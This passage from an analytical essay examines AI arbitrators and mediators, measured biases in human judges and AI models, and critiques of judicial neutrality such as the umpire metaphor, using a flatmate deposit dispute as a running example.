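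Imbalances of power are harder for mediators to handle. In 1981 Lawrence Susskind argued that mediators in environmental disputes should take some responsibility for whether the agreement was fair, including to people who took no part in the negotiations. Joseph Stulberg replied that a mediator with her own view of a fair result would lose the neutrality that made the parties willing to talk to her. Under the Model Standards, a mediator should look for ways to help a party who has trouble understanding the options or taking part. This help does not extend to improving that party's bargain. If Ines is slow with figures, the mediator can show her the sums but should not tell her to hold out for another £20.

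### The AAA's AI arbitrator

In November 2025, the AAA and its international division, the ICDR, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties that can be decided on documents alone. Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that actually generates awards. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a case goes through these steps:

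1. Both parties agree to use the tool. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. They submit their claims and evidence. There are no live witnesses.
3. The tool summarises what each party has submitted, and the parties check that it has understood them.
4. The tool analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which the parties do not see.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis and the draft, revises them if necessary, and issues the binding award.

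The AAA trained the tool on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to its announcement before the launch (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The method may be difficult to extend because few other fields have so many cases decided only on documents (Law360, 2025).

Letting the parties check the summaries is the best feature of this design. If the tool mistakes a builder's quotation for an invoice, he can correct it before the mistake affects the result. But an accurate summary can still make his best argument easy to miss, and he cannot check how much weight the draft gives that argument.

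The human review is harder to assess. The Quebec court that annulled Michel Jeanniot's award objected that he had delegated his decision to AI. Parties in the AAA's process, by contrast, agree to an AI draft, and the AAA tells them that the decision remains the human arbitrator's. The arbitrator may still be inclined to accept the draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI if the award contained no obvious errors. The AAA could answer part of that question by publishing how often its arbitrators change the result, and by slipping drafts with deliberate mistakes into their training.

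The AAA's own early testing showed cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. *International Arbitration* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, reports a more optimistic AAA projection that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%. None of these figures measures whether the awards are right, and Akin Gump was still waiting for reliable data on their quality.

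The AAA had planned to extend the tool to other industries and larger claims in 2026. At the end of May, KJK's *AAA ICDR® Introduces an AI Arbitrator* (2026) still described it as limited to a narrow set of cases. In September, the AAA's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reported that arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than those who did not. Experience may have reassured them, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to use it.

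### Experiments with AI mediators

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which Michael Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, is the best-known experiment on AI mediation. People in Britain were placed in small groups, and each person wrote an opinion on a public question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the best predicted support, collected criticisms, and produced a revised version.

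More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together. But the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Nobody had to pay or give up anything, so the task was closer to drafting a joint statement than to settling a dispute.

*Robots in the Middle*, also from 2024, covered more ordinary disputes. Jinzhe Tan, Hannes Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 dispute scenarios and had both people and language models choose how a mediator should intervene and write the message. In a blind comparison, evaluators rated the models' choice of intervention at least as good as the human one in 62% of cases, and the models' message at least as good in 84%. Because the disputes had no real parties, the study could not show whether the messages would lead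 to settlements.

*ProMediate* (2025) tested AI mediators in whole negotiations, where the mediator also has to decide when to speak, but the parties were simulated. In its hardest setting, consensus rose by 10.7% with a mediator built on research into social behaviour and by 7.0% with a generic one. Simulated parties may be easier to bring together than people, since language models tend to be agreeable. A more convincing test would use pairs of people with their own money in dispute, compare the AI with trained mediators, and check months later whether the parties had kept their agreements.

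### What an assistant could borrow

Once Rob invites Ines to give her side, the two of them could agree on what question to settle, what each may submit, and whether the result will bind them. They could also choose whether the assistant advises Rob alone, helps them both negotiate, or decides the question.

The AAA's products already separate some of these roles. BriefGlance's *AAA's AI Arbitration Platform Wins Awards, Signals Shift in Dispute Resolution* mentions a "Resolution Simulator", which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision. The decision is based on only one side's account, but the product's name makes clear that it is a forecast. An assistant that tells Rob "you're right" gives him a similar one-sided forecast without labeling it as one.

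The disclosures could be short, but they should tell Ines whether the developer has an interest in the dispute, whether Rob pays for the account, and what he has already told the assistant about her. The service should generate them from its records, because models do not reliably disclose their own biases. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* similarly asks human mediators to disclose any technology they use, get every party's informed consent, and let people who are uncomfortable with it leave the mediation. Thirty days to object would be far too long for a £300 dispute, but Ines should have at least an evening, and a real alternative if she says no.

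An AI system may be better than a person at changing from mediator to arbitrator. Mediators often speak to each side in private, and Ines might admit to the mediator that she once put a hot pan on the worktop. A human mediator who becomes the arbitrator when the talks fail can't forget this. The International Bar Association allows the change only if the parties expressly agree beforehand, and the arbitrator must resign if she comes to doubt her own impartiality. An AI service could instead give the decision to a fresh copy of the model that has seen only what both sides agreed to submit. The flatmates would have to trust the service to keep the private conversations from the new copy, so an auditor should check that it does.

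### When one side never agreed or cannot refuse

None of this helps if Ines does not answer the invitation. Under the arbitrators' rules, her silence can count as a waiver only if she has already agreed to arbitrate. If she hasn't, the assistant can only advise Rob, and he should not tell her that "the AI decided".

A formal agreement to arbitrate can also mean very little. David Heller, who delivered food for Uber in Ontario, had accepted standard terms that sent disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting a case would have cost him US$14,500, most of what he earned in a year. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the clause was invalid because it was unconscionable. An AI arbitrator would remove the fee and the travel, but one party would still have to accept terms the other had written.

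Suppose Ines's next lease sends deposit disputes to an AI system that her landlord has chosen and pays for. She can refuse only by living somewhere else, so even full disclosure would not protect her the way it protects people who can easily refuse. The system would need safeguards closer to a court's, such as an independent body to choose it and a right to have a person decide the dispute again. Regulation already provides a little of this protection. As Akin Gump notes, the EU's AI Act classes some systems for alternative dispute resolution as high-risk and places most of the resulting duties on their developers.

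California requires arbitration providers to publish data about their cases, which let Colvin compare employers' success with different arbitrators. A similar rule for AI systems would let researchers check whether landlords who paid for many decisions also won a larger share of them.

Mediation has a similar problem. In 1991 the law professor Trina Grillo criticised California's compulsory mediation of custody disputes, arguing that it could pressure women into agreements and treat their justified anger as an obstacle. Under the Model Standards, a mediator who learns of domestic abuse must take appropriate steps, which may include ending the mediation. An assistant is less likely to notice abuse. If Rob were threatening Ines, he could sit beside her while she typed that she agreed to everything. Before treating her answers as consent, a service could contact her separately and give her a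 way to leave the process without Rob learning that she chose to.

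## Measured bias in judges and in AI models

Disclosure rules cover interests that a judge or arbitrator knows about. Researchers have also looked for influences that judges would not think to disclose, such as how long ago they ate. Recently, researchers have begun to give AI models some of the same tests.

Bias in judges is hard to measure. Researchers can compare rulings in real cases, but no two cases are identical, so a difference between rulings may come from the facts. Experiments avoid this problem by giving judges case files that differ in only one detail, but they rely on volunteers who spend an hour or less on an imaginary case. The evidence is most convincing when both methods lead to the same conclusion.

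### Hunger and the parole boards

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges, mostly on requests for early release. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges choose the easier option, which is to deny the request.

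This explanation works only if the cases at the end of a session are as strong as those at the beginning. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the boards usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners win parole less often anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they adjusted for legal representation. But *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) points out that they did not report how much this adjustment reduced the decline.

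The size of the effect also made psychologists suspicious. Daniel Lakens joked that if hunger affected people as strongly as it seemed to affect the judges, society would "fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% equals a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice what psychologists usually call large. When 23 laboratories jointly tested whether mental effort wears people out in this way, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

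Glöckner showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same pattern. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took longer, about 7.4 minutes against 5.2. Suppose a judge wants to stop on time and can roughly guess from the file how long the next case will take. In Glöckner's simulation, when five minutes remain, only 12% of the cases that the prisoner would win are short enough to start, compared with 46% of those he would lose. Since prisoners win 36% of all cases, their share of the cases she starts is:

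(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

The longer cases are left until after the break, when they raise the success rate. Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about the next case. When Glöckner simulated a judge without that knowledge, the decline was only about 15%. It arose because he, like the original researchers, left out the last 5% of cases, which were more often long ones.

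Two of the original researchers later collected new data from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings, including the last cases in each session, and found that the approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. They concluded that neither lawyers nor time management explained the fall. They also estimated that early release made prisoners less likely to return to prison, so the extra refusals late in a session probably did harm.

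An effect of that size is more believable, but hunger may not be the cause. Sultan Mehmood and colleagues reported in 2023 that Muslim judges in Pakistan and India acquitted more defendants when the daily Ramadan fast was longer, by about 10% for each extra hour. Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, reproduced the result, though it was no longer statistically significant under one alternative method. Judges may be more merciful during Ramadan for religious reasons, but hungry judges are evidently not always harsher.

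People who favour automation often cite the parole study because machines do not need meal breaks. Chatziathanasiou objects that citing it makes the courts look worse than they are, which distorts the comparison with AI. Even the smaller effect would be a serious injustice to prisoners whose cases come up late, but regular breaks would be a much simpler remedy than an AI judge.

### Sentences and dice

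People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just considered, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, tested this effect in German legal professionals. In one experiment, participants read about a shoplifter and rolled two dice to set the prosecutor's demand in months. The researchers had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 9 chose an average sentence of about eight months, and those who rolled a 3 chose about five.

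The same researchers found a similar effect when the number came from an unqualified person. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe judges who considered a sentencing demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The judges gave sentences almost eight months longer when the student demanded 34 months than when the student demanded 12 months for the same crime.

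Anchoring has held up better under later scrutiny than the hungry judge effect. Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki combined the experiments on legal decisions and found an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies that included a group with no anchor, according to a summary by Palo Alto University. They also found signs that journals had published positive results more readily, so the true figure may be lower. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results from many fields, still shows a large effect after correcting for this. The effect shrinks or disappears when the number is merely present and people aren't asked to consider it.

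A case number on the cover of a file is therefore unlikely to do much harm, but a judge has to consider a prosecutor's demand or a claim for damages. She could protect herself by writing down her own figure before she reads anyone else's. If Rob told an assistant that Ines should pay £250 of the £300, the assistant could take the same precaution by estimating her share in a fresh conversation that left out his figure.

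### Race

Jeffrey Rachlinski and colleagues tested 133 American trial judges for a 2009 article, *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* The judges took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair Black and White faces with good and bad words. About 87% of the White judges paired good words with White faces more quickly than with Black faces. The Black judges showed no clear preference as a group.

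The judges also decided imaginary cases. Two were about young offenders whose race was not mentioned. Before some of the judges read these cases, a computer flashed words that Americans associate with Black people, too fast for the judges to read consciously. Among the judges shown these words, those with a stronger preference for White faces tended to choose harsher outcomes. In another case, which stated the defendant's race, White judges convicted Black and White defendants about equally often, while Black judges convicted White defendants more often than Black defendants.

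Rachlinski and colleagues concluded that judges can compensate for bias when they notice that race is involved and want to be fair. But judges who see race mentioned in an experiment may guess its purpose and take more care than they would in ordinary cases. The study's implicit association test is also a fairly poor predictor of how an individual will behave.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported in 2023 that Black men received federal sentences 13.4% longer than White men's, after adjusting for factors such as the offence and criminal history. The sentencing data cannot show exactly where this gap comes from, and some of it may come from prosecutors' decisions or from facts missing from the records.

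The evidence on ethnicity in Israeli parole hearings has also shifted. Danziger and colleagues found no significant difference between Jewish and Arab prisoners. *Access to Justice via Parole*, an analysis of 2,361 cases, found that minority prisoners were less likely to win parole, though the gap appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the cases. Finding no bias in one set of rulings is therefore weak evidence that a court is unbiased.

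### Which judge hears the case

When a court assigns cases at random, each judge should get a similar mix, so large differences between judges' results must come mostly from the judges. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag used this reasoning in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. Nationwide, female judges granted asylum in about 54% of cases and male judges in about 37%.

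A 2016 analysis by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the problem persisted. It estimated that a typical applicant's chances of being granted asylum varied by 47 percentage points depending on the judge for people who had applied on their own initiative, and by 57 points for those who had applied as a defence against deportation.

We cannot tell from these figures whether the strict judges or the generous ones were closer to the law. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and lack the independence of ordinary federal judges, so the gaps may be narrower elsewhere. But the applicants could not choose their judge, and for many the assignment affected the outcome more than anything they could say at the hearing.

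### Judges' opinion of themselves, and a point in their favour

Rachlinski and colleagues asked 36 judges at a conference how well they avoided racial prejudice compared with the others in the room. Thirty-five put themselves in the top half. In an earlier study, published in 2001, about 88% of federal magistrate judges thought they were reversed on appeal less often than the average magistrate judge. Most people overrate themselves in this way, but judges also rule on requests for their own recusal.

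Professional training seems to protect judges against some kinds of bias. In 2016 Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 253 state judges and a sample of the public two problems about the meaning of a statute. One asked whether people who left water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. In one version, they had left the containers to help migrants crossing the border illegally. Members of the public tended to interpret the law according to their political and cultural outlook, but the judges did not.

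When Kahan and colleagues asked about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, the judges divided politically much as the public did, but they set their politics aside when they read a statute. The lawyers in the study did this nearly as well as the judges, and law students fell between the lawyers and the public, so the skill probably comes from legal training and practice. The study used ordinary legal problems, however, so the result may not extend to the constitutional disputes that reach the U.S. Supreme Court.

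### One car accident, eight versions

A few researchers have given judges and AI models the same case. The best-designed comparison uses a fictional car-accident lawsuit that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann wrote for an experiment with 61 U.S. federal judges. GPT-5 decided it correctly all 200 times. In the lawsuit, a woman was badly hurt while her friend was driving, and another judge had already valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Nebraska law let her recover the full amount, but Kansas law capped it at $250,000. The judges in the experiment had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

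Klerman and Spamann varied three details, each with two settings, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions:

- **The court.** Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived at the time.
- **The accident.** Either it happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
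- **Sympathy.** Either Parker or Rodgers was the more appealing person. One might be a paramedic, for example, and the other a drug dealer.

This design lets researchers measure the effect of each detail separately. For sympathy, they can compare the four versions in which Parker is more sympathetic with the four in which Rodgers is, because the other details are balanced between the two groups. Sympathy had little effect. The judges applied the cap in 33% of cases when Rodgers was more sympathetic and in 29% when Parker was.

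The law affected the judges' choices less than one might expect. The table, calculated from the results that Posner and Saran reprint, shows how many judges chose the legally correct state.

| Court | Correct law gave full damages | Correct law capped damages |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | 7 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota (standard) | 16 of 25 | 6 of 23 |

Overall, 32 of the 61 judges (52%) followed the law. They did so in 23 of the 33 cases where the law gave Parker everything, but in only 9 of the 28 where it imposed the cap. This fits Posner and Saran's suggestion that many judges objected to the cap itself, whether or not Parker was likeable, but the sample is too small to be sure.

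Some judges were also simply confused. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who chose the wrong state, 14 wrote that the friends lived in different states. Rodgers had moved away after the accident, but the choice depended on where the friends lived when the car crashed. Judges in real cases have clerks, colleagues and more than 50 minutes, so they would probably catch more of these mistakes.

The judges followed Wyoming's rule more often than South Dakota's standard. Firm rules may constrain judges better, or judges may find the place of the accident a more natural choice than the friends' home state. Klerman and Spamann acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the two states' laws differ in content as well as in form.

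Posner and Saran add that South Dakota's standard may leave a judge free to choose the law of the place of the accident. In that case, only the Wyoming versions would have a clear right answer, and 10 of the 13 judges given those versions got it right. GPT-5's perfect score would then be a much smaller improvement on the judges' results.

Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of its answers, GPT-4o in 90% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it was right in every South Dakota version and wrong in every Wyoming one. It seems to have applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of the court's own rule. If researchers had tested only the South Dakota versions, GPT-4.1 would have scored as high as GPT-5.

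### The general's appeal

In Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI*, sympathy swayed the human judges but not GPT-4o. The study used a case that Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 federal judges and later to 91 law students. The case was based on a real appeal at the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

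Some participants received a precedent that favoured the general, and others received one that supported his conviction. In some versions of the case he expressed deep regret and joined a reconciliation commission, while in others he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. When the precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld it every time if the general was unrepentant but only 40% of the time if he was remorseful. The students upheld it about 90% of the time and GPT-4o almost always, whether or not he showed remorse.

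No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons, so a prosecutor who lost the case could not have learned from the opinions what had probably decided it. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the conviction and then voted to overturn it, presumably by mistake, whereas GPT-4o's votes never contradicted its reasons.

The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so a few votes could change the results. The judges upheld the remorseful general's conviction more often when precedent was against it, which makes little sense and may be due to chance. The comparison with GPT-4o was also uneven, because the model could not process the whole file and worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran report that tests on many other models largely confirmed their GPT-4o findings. The eight models in the car-accident experiment showed no effect of sympathy either.

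### Victims and prestige

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for two other human tendencies. People often judge a victim to be more moral than an otherwise identical person who was not harmed. They also let prestige in one area affect their judgments in another. Liu changed one detail at a time, such as whether a classmate had broken a student's iPad, and usually averaged ten answers from each model.

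| What Liu measured | People, in earlier studies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra moral credit for a victim, on a 9-point scale | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Damages against a prestigious company, compared with an ordinary one | 3 times as much | 1.6 to 3 times as much |
| Extra prison time for a doctor who embezzles, compared with a receptionist | 8 months | −3 to 13 months |
| Rise in the likelihood of a death sentence, on a 10-point scale, when the expert witness came from Ohio State instead of Yale | 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

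The prestige of an expert's university affected the models' judgments much less than people's, but most models gave victims more extra credit than people did. The human figures come from other experiments with different stories, so only large differences between models and people are informative. A larger award against a famous company may be partly legitimate, since courts sometimes consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages.

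Liu also tested whether models rated a sexual assault victim less favorably if she had earlier consented to some intimacy, as people tend to do. Only two models answered both versions, and both gave the woman the maximum score of nine each time. The test found no difference, but it could not have revealed a small one because the scores were at the top of the scale.

The variation among a single model's awards was more worrying than some of the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the company case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. With a range that wide, a defendant would care more about which award the court happened to receive than about the model's average bias.

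### Instructions and safeguards

The federal judges in these experiments had all sworn to "administer justice without respect to persons", and a code of conduct required them to avoid bias. The oath and the code can still help, for example by making judges take care when a file mentions race, but they can do little about an influence that the judge does not notice. Training also has limits. Liu cites research in which reductions in implicit bias lasted only a few hours to a few days.

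Withholding biasing information works better than asking a judge to ignore it. In 2005 Andrew Wistrich and colleagues asked judges to disregard evidence that the law did not allow them to use. Many could not disregard a settlement demand or a confidential conversation with a lawyer, though they did ignore what the police had found in an unlawful search. AI models have the same difficulty. When Christian and Mazor told two models to ignore which party was the user, the instruction helped far less than consulting a fresh copy of the model that had never been told which party that was.

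Blinding has limits, because a decision-maker sometimes needs the fact that might bias her. An asylum judge cannot decide whether someone would be in danger in their home country without knowing which country it is. Even after a person's race is removed from a file, a name or postcode can reveal it.

Panels are useful when judges make different mistakes, but less useful when the judges divide into camps. If half of a court's judges granted nearly every asylum claim and the other half refused nearly every one, a random panel of three would still have a majority from one camp, and the applicant's chances would depend on which camp that was. A panel of three copies of one AI model would be even worse, because all three would share any bias the model had.

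An appeal puts the case before new judges, but appeal courts vary too. *Refugee Roulette* found that the federal appeals court in Chicago sent back about 36% of asylum cases for reconsideration, while the one in Richmond, Virginia, sent back about 2%. An appeal court that sees one case at a time may also miss a bias that appears only across hundreds of rulings.

Publishing statistics on bias has had mixed results. Professional basketball referees used to call slightly more fouls on players of another race. Devin Pope, Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that this bias disappeared after newspapers reported it in 2007. Researchers at Syracuse University have published asylum rates for individual immigration judges since 2006, yet the Government Accountability Office still found large gaps between judges ten years later. Referees have supervisors who review their calls and decide who works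 the important games. Publishing statistics probably changes little unless someone is able and willing to act on them.

A developer can change its model and, unlike a court, can run the same case thousands of times beforehand. Before a deposit scheme let a model decide disputes like Ines and Rob's, it could vary the tenant's name, the landlord's demand and the order of the two accounts to see which changed the verdict. It should also give the same files to experienced adjudicators, because a model whose verdicts stayed the same through all three changes might still decide claims about worktops wrongly.

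## The umpire metaphor and critiques of judicial neutrality

In September 2005, John Roberts told the senators considering him for Chief Justice that judges are like umpires. He said umpires "don't make the rules, they apply them", and promised to remember that his job was "to call balls and strikes, and not to pitch or bat" (U.S. Courts, *Chief Justice Roberts Statement*).

Comparing judges to umpires implies that the rules exist before the case and that a judge can apply them without drawing on her own values. Confirmation Tales' *The Umpire Strikes Back* defends the metaphor as a rebuke to senators who wanted justices to override democratic laws out of sympathy. The metaphor is hard to fault as advice about a judge's attitude, since Ines would not want a judge who had set out to help Rob win. It is much more doubtful as a description of how judges reach decisions, and it does not fully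 describe umpires either.

### Umpires and their mistakes

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue examined about 1.5 million ball and strike calls in a 2016 article, using camera records of where each pitch went. Umpires were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike, even when comparing pitches in the same location. The effect more than doubled near the edge of the strike zone. The likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely. Asylum judges showed the same pattern, a resemblance to umpires that Roberts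 did not intend. They were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse a claim if they had granted the one before.

Etan Green and David Daniels also found that umpires tend to shrink the strike zone when one more strike would put the batter out, and to enlarge it when one more ball would let him walk. They seem to avoid the call that ends the at-bat. This bias may feel like restraint, but it helps whichever player is closer to losing.

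### What the cameras settled

In 2026, Major League Baseball let batters, pitchers and catchers challenge an umpire's ball or strike call immediately after it was made, under the Automated Ball-Strike system, which uses cameras to decide the challenge. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) explains that each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right.

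Players challenged 10,557 calls during the regular season, and the system overturned 5,686 of them, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). That figure covers only challenged calls, and CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported in April that players were challenging about 2.6% of ball and strike calls. At that rate, the system overturns about 1.4% of all ball and strike calls. The umpires' true error rate is higher, because players don't challenge every mistake.

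The success rate also depends on who challenges and when. Catchers won 59% of their challenges and batters 49%. By mid-June, players had won 59% of challenges to the first pitch a batter faced, but only 38% when the next ball or strike would end his turn at bat. Players probably make more doubtful challenges when more is at stake, as litigants do with appeals. A low reversal rate is therefore weak evidence that a court, or a model with an appeal process, makes few mistakes.

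Cameras can measure where the ball went, but people had to decide where the strike zone is. For 2026, Major League Baseball defined the zone as a flat rectangle 17 inches wide at the middle of the plate. It runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* compares this with the older definition, which put the top midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of his pants as he stood ready to swing.

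A batter who crouches therefore used to have a lower strike zone than an upright batter of the same height, but now their zones are the same. TSN pointed out that this change helps upright batters and hurts those with a pronounced crouch. Where the zone is measured also matters, because a curveball that drops as it crosses the plate can be inside the old zone at the front edge and below the new one at the middle. The league changed its height criteria several times during minor-league trials, according to *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System*, and cameras could not have determined which criteria it should settle on.

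The Volokh Conspiracy's *Roberts' Umpire Analogy is not Quite as Simple as it Seems* (2005) answered Roberts with an old joke about three umpires. In the usual version, the first says he calls pitches as they are, the second says he calls them as he sees them, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The third umpire's claim no longer holds, because a machine can overrule him. But the league still decides what counts as a strike. A pitch at 54% of a batter's height is a ball because the league set the top of the strike zone at 53.5%. *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from the umpire-grading site Umpire Scorecards, calls the change "a formal redefinition of what a strike is".

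Roberts's own court spends much of its time on questions like the league's. The Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches but doesn't define the term, so the justices have to decide which searches are unreasonable. A trial judge deciding whether Rob's photograph is genuine has a job closer to an umpire's.

### Rules that permit two answers

Formalism is the view that judges do or should follow legal rules alone, and realism is the view that other considerations also shape their decisions. The American lawyers who developed legal realism in the 1920s and 1930s argued that a skilled lawyer can often find respectable legal support for either side of a disputed case. If the rules permit both results, something besides the rules must explain the judge's choice. The realists did not claim that rules are useless.

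In 1950, Karl Llewellyn listed accepted principles for reading statutes, each paired with an equally accepted principle that led the other way. For example, a court may not go beyond a statute's text, but it may do so to carry out the statute's purpose. A judge can truthfully cite either principle, but neither specifies when to use the other.

A paper by Eric Alston and William Lehr, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), identifies three situations in which existing law does not determine the outcome. New technology may create facts nobody foresaw. A legal standard may be too imprecise to settle a case even when everyone agrees on the facts. Or the judge may have to weigh values that have no common scale. The worktop is an example of imprecision, because Ines and Rob could agree that a pale ring appeared after two years of ordinary cooking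 and still disagree about whether it is fair wear and tear.

A developer's rules leave the same kind of gap. An assistant told to be fair to both flatmates still has to decide whether fairness means splitting losses equally or making each flatmate pay for what they damaged. Training determines which meaning the assistant uses, usually without anyone having considered the question.

Instructions may do little to change the tendencies a model acquired in training. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal and told it to decide as a legal realist would. It still upheld the remorseful general's conviction every time, as it had when told to be a formalist. The only change was in its explanation, which now cited the realities of modern warfare in support of the same rule. A model may therefore mention policy in its reasons without having given policy any weight.

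### Choosing a starting point

Sunstein criticized the baseline judges use to decide what is neutral. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week. The usual criticism is that the justices imposed their own economic views. In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), Sunstein argued that they had also made a less obvious mistake by treating the existing distribution of property and bargaining power as natural. This made limiting bakers' hours look like a departure from neutrality that took something from employers to benefit workers.

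But employers' bargaining power also depended on law, since courts enforced the property and contract rules behind it. The Court came close to saying this in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), when it upheld a minimum wage for women. It reasoned that if employers pay less than workers need to live on, the public has to make up the difference, so having no minimum wage amounts to "a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

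The new strike zone raises the same problem. People who think the zone should depend on a batter's stance will say the league has taken something from batters who crouch, while people who think it should depend on height will say those batters have lost an unfair advantage. Neither side can settle the argument by asking the league to be neutral.

A starting point that someone chose can still be a good one, and the old property rules might be the best ones available. Sunstein objected that judges had not defended those rules. He wanted better reasons for the starting point, without giving up neutrality altogether.

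An AI model has starting assumptions before anyone asks it a question. Its training text often describes rent caps as interference in the market and far less often describes eviction law that way, though both affect what a landlord can charge. A model that continues familiar patterns will tend to treat the cap as the position that needs justification. The developer's rules can have the same effect, for example by requiring the model to treat a position as settled once there is a consensus.

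The starting point can matter just as much in a private quarrel. Suppose Rob asks an assistant how he and Ines should split the cost of a burnt worktop, and nobody knows who burnt it. An assistant that starts from an equal split will ask Rob why Ines should pay more. One that starts from responsibility will ask who used the kitchen most, and Ines, who cooked every evening, will have to defend herself. Her lawyer could challenge that starting point in court, but only Rob can notice it in his chat. An assistant could at least name its starting point and say whether another would change the result. Developers could also test for hidden starting points by asking a model why a landlord may raise the rent and why a city may stop him, then comparing how much justification it requires for each.

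### The judge without a viewpoint

Feminist and critical scholars examined the judge's own perspective. Martha Minow, in *Justice Engendered* (1987), argued that judges who see a person as "different" are comparing her with someone they have not mentioned. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a company's disability insurance did not discriminate against women by leaving out pregnancy, because it covered the same risks for both sexes. Pregnancy looked like an additional risk only because the justices treated a worker who could not become pregnant as the norm. Congress changed the law two years later.

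Judith Resnik's *On the Bias* (1988) questioned the ideal of the detached judge. All judges have ties to other people and to institutions, and the ideal can hide the ties that most judges share. A case from 1975 shows how this affects recusal. Women had accused the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell of sex discrimination, and the firm asked Judge Constance Baker Motley, a Black woman and former civil rights lawyer, to step aside. The firm overlooked that its objection to her sex applied equally to her male colleagues. Motley refused, pointing out that if sex or race were enough to disqualify a judge, nobody on the court could hear the case.

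In a 1986 article, Duncan Kennedy, a leader of the left-wing critical legal studies movement, imagined himself as a judge who wants to rule for striking bus drivers, although the law seems to require an order against them. The law constrains him because he cannot ignore it. But he can keep looking for a better argument, and he may find one. A judge content with the obvious answer would have stopped sooner. A judge's politics can therefore influence the result by affecting which questions the judge works harder on, even if every argument the judge publishes is sound.

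A model that reasons before it answers might accept a convenient conclusion after a few steps but examine an inconvenient one at length. Researchers could check for this by comparing how long a model looks for objections when its first answer favours the user and when it does not.

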